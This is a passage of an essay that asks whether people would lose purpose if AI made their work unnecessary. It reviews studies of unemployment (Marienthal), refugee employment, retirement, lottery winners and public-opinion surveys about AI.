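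Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* is the closest thing to a survey of the profession. It draws on conversations in July with more than twenty people at mathematics' main international congress, from incoming graduate students to prize-winners. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future. Even those who expected AI to surpass them at everything denied that mathematics would then be "solved", because finding proofs was only one of their aims. They were not a random sample, and some might answer differently now, after the autumn results.

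Jacob Tsimerman was more pessimistic. He felt "quite confident" that AI would soon be far better than professional mathematicians at what they do. He had just won a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, when he announced at the congress that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. His case suggests that someone can quickly replace one serious purpose with another. But his new purpose depends on people being able to influence how AI turns out, and if the control step is right, they will eventually lose that ability.

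### A village without work

*Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) is the best-known study of people who lost their work. It describes an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around the start of the Great Depression. The village had 1,486 inhabitants when the researchers studied it in the winter of 1931–32, and about three-quarters of its 478 families were living on unemployment relief. The researchers visited homes, collected family budgets and records of how people spent the day, and timed villagers as they walked down the main street.

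The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many books from the workers' library as they had in 1929, even though it had stopped charging for loans. Many men walked slowly and stopped often. They struggled to say what they had done all day, and one wrote of his morning, "In the meantime, midday comes around."

Poverty explains part of this. Families who kept making plans had noticeably more money, on average, than families who had given up, and hungry people have little energy for reading. But the village's women make a rough comparison group, because they were as poor as the men yet walked faster and stopped less. Jahoda and her colleagues describe them as unpaid but not unemployed, since they still had to cook, mend and look after children on almost no money. Even so, many wanted to return to the factory, and not only for the wages.

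The difference between the men and women suggests that having tasks that other people depend on helps, which fits Bostrom's comparison of practical necessity to an exoskeleton. This is far from proof, because men in 1931 had grown up expecting to support their families, and unemployment may have shamed them in a way it didn't shame their wives.

An experiment in Bangladesh separates the effects of work from those of money more cleanly. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps. They offered some refugees a simple paid job for several weeks and gave others about the same amount of money without any work. The job improved mental well-being considerably more than the money did. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

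So even a modest, temporary job can benefit people in ways beyond the wage. But the refugees had very little else to do, and local rules kept most of them from working elsewhere. People with gardens, choirs and the freedom to travel might benefit much less from a job like this.

### Retiring and winning the lottery

Retirement also ends paid work, but it appears to have the opposite effect on purpose. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) used data on 8,113 American adults from a survey that follows the same people over many years. The survey measures purpose by asking people how far they agree with statements about having aims and direction in life.

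Yemiscigil and her colleagues found that retirement substantially increased Americans' sense of purpose, mainly among people of lower socioeconomic status who left jobs they found dissatisfying. Comparing retired people with workers would be misleading, because someone who already feels aimless, perhaps because of illness, may be more likely to retire. The researchers therefore made use of the ages at which Americans become eligible for state pensions. Many people retire on reaching one of these ages, but the birthday is unlikely to change their sense of purpose except through retirement.

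This is good evidence against the idea that people need a job to have a purpose. It doesn't rule out that they need others to depend on them, since retired people often look after grandchildren, sit on committees or nurse a sick spouse. Because of the method, the results also apply mostly to people who retire because a pension becomes available. Lederman, or a surgeon who loves her work and stays until she is seventy-five, might react quite differently to retirement.

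Lottery winners can stop working much earlier in life. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won little or nothing, so the difference in winnings was largely due to chance. The large winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect did not appear to fade even after more than a decade. The effect was small, roughly 0.04 of a standard deviation for each $100,000, and the effects on happiness and mental health were even smaller.

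But most Swedish winners didn't stop working. A related study by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1.1% of the prize, or about $1,100 a year for a $100,000 prize. The lottery studies show that money which makes work less necessary doesn't generally make people miserable. They provide much less evidence about life without work, and Lindqvist and his colleagues measured satisfaction and happiness, not meaning.

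### Why losing a job differs from leaving one

The most obvious reason Marienthal's weavers fared worse than American pensioners is that the pensioners had a reliable income, while the weavers lived on relief that would run out. The part of the harm that came from financial insecurity would not carry over to the comfortable future in the pet argument.

Whether people chose to stop working also matters. A teacher who retires has usually thought about it for years, and she may already have joined a walking group or promised to help her daughter with the baby. If her school dismissed her instead, she would have the same free time but none of these plans. She would also have to live with the school's judgment that it could do without her, whereas someone who retires by choice can still believe that people would have liked her to stay.

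Retirement is also more respectable than unemployment. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, used German survey data to follow long-term unemployed people who reached retirement. They had no job to leave, so retiring changed their daily lives much less than it changes a worker's. Yet their life satisfaction rose considerably, most likely because people no longer expected them to work. Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, found something similar in Britain, where unemployed people, especially men, were less unhappy when more of those around them were also unemployed.

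People whom AI had made redundant would not have chosen to stop working, as the weavers had not, but they would be secure like the pensioners and would have little reason to feel ashamed if everyone else was in the same position. One of the consolations Aaronson saw for Moshkovitz was that everyone in her field who cared about solving clearly stated problems now faced the same situation. There is some reason, then, to expect that people would feel less useless than the unemployed do today, and that children who had never known anything else would feel the least useless.

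However, the people in these studies still had some use. Marienthal's men could vote, and the factory might have reopened. American pensioners paid taxes, gave advice and brought up grandchildren. They also lived among people whose work was needed, and could be proud of a son who was a nurse or a former apprentice who now ran the workshop. Lee could leave Go for something machines could not yet do. Nobody has studied a society in which no one was needed and no one could affect what happened, because there has never been one.

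The closest historical example may be landed aristocrats, who did not need to work and often seemed content without it. But they owned the land and usually had a large say in government, so they were much more like pet owners than pets.

### What people expect

Surveys about AI usually ask about jobs, privacy or safety, and few ask directly about meaning. Elon University's *Being Human in 2035* (Anderson and Rainie, 2025) came close. It asked roughly 300 technology experts how AI was likely to change twelve human capacities and behaviours over the next decade, including people's sense of identity and purpose. More of the experts expected identity and purpose to change for the worse than for the better, and the same was true of eight other capacities and behaviours. The experts chose whether to respond, so their answers don't represent experts in general, and even a representative group might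 be poor at predicting how other people will feel.

The General Social Survey, which has studied Americans since 1972, asks workers whether they would continue to work if they had enough money to live as comfortably as they liked for the rest of their lives. In most years, roughly 70% have said they would. The behaviour of Swedish lottery winners suggests that many of them mean it, although few prizes are big enough to test the claim fully. But the question assumes that there would still be work worth doing. Chapman's village might satisfy people who would keep their jobs for the companionship or routine, but it would not satisfy those who want to be useful.

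The Pew Research Center (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, asked 5,023 American adults whether the growing use of AI would make people better or worse at several things. For thinking creatively, 53% expected people to get worse and 16% expected them to get better. Half expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships, which Amodei and Chapman both expect to provide much of life's meaning once work is gone, and only 5% expected them to get better. These are opinions about the AI people know now, not about superintelligence.
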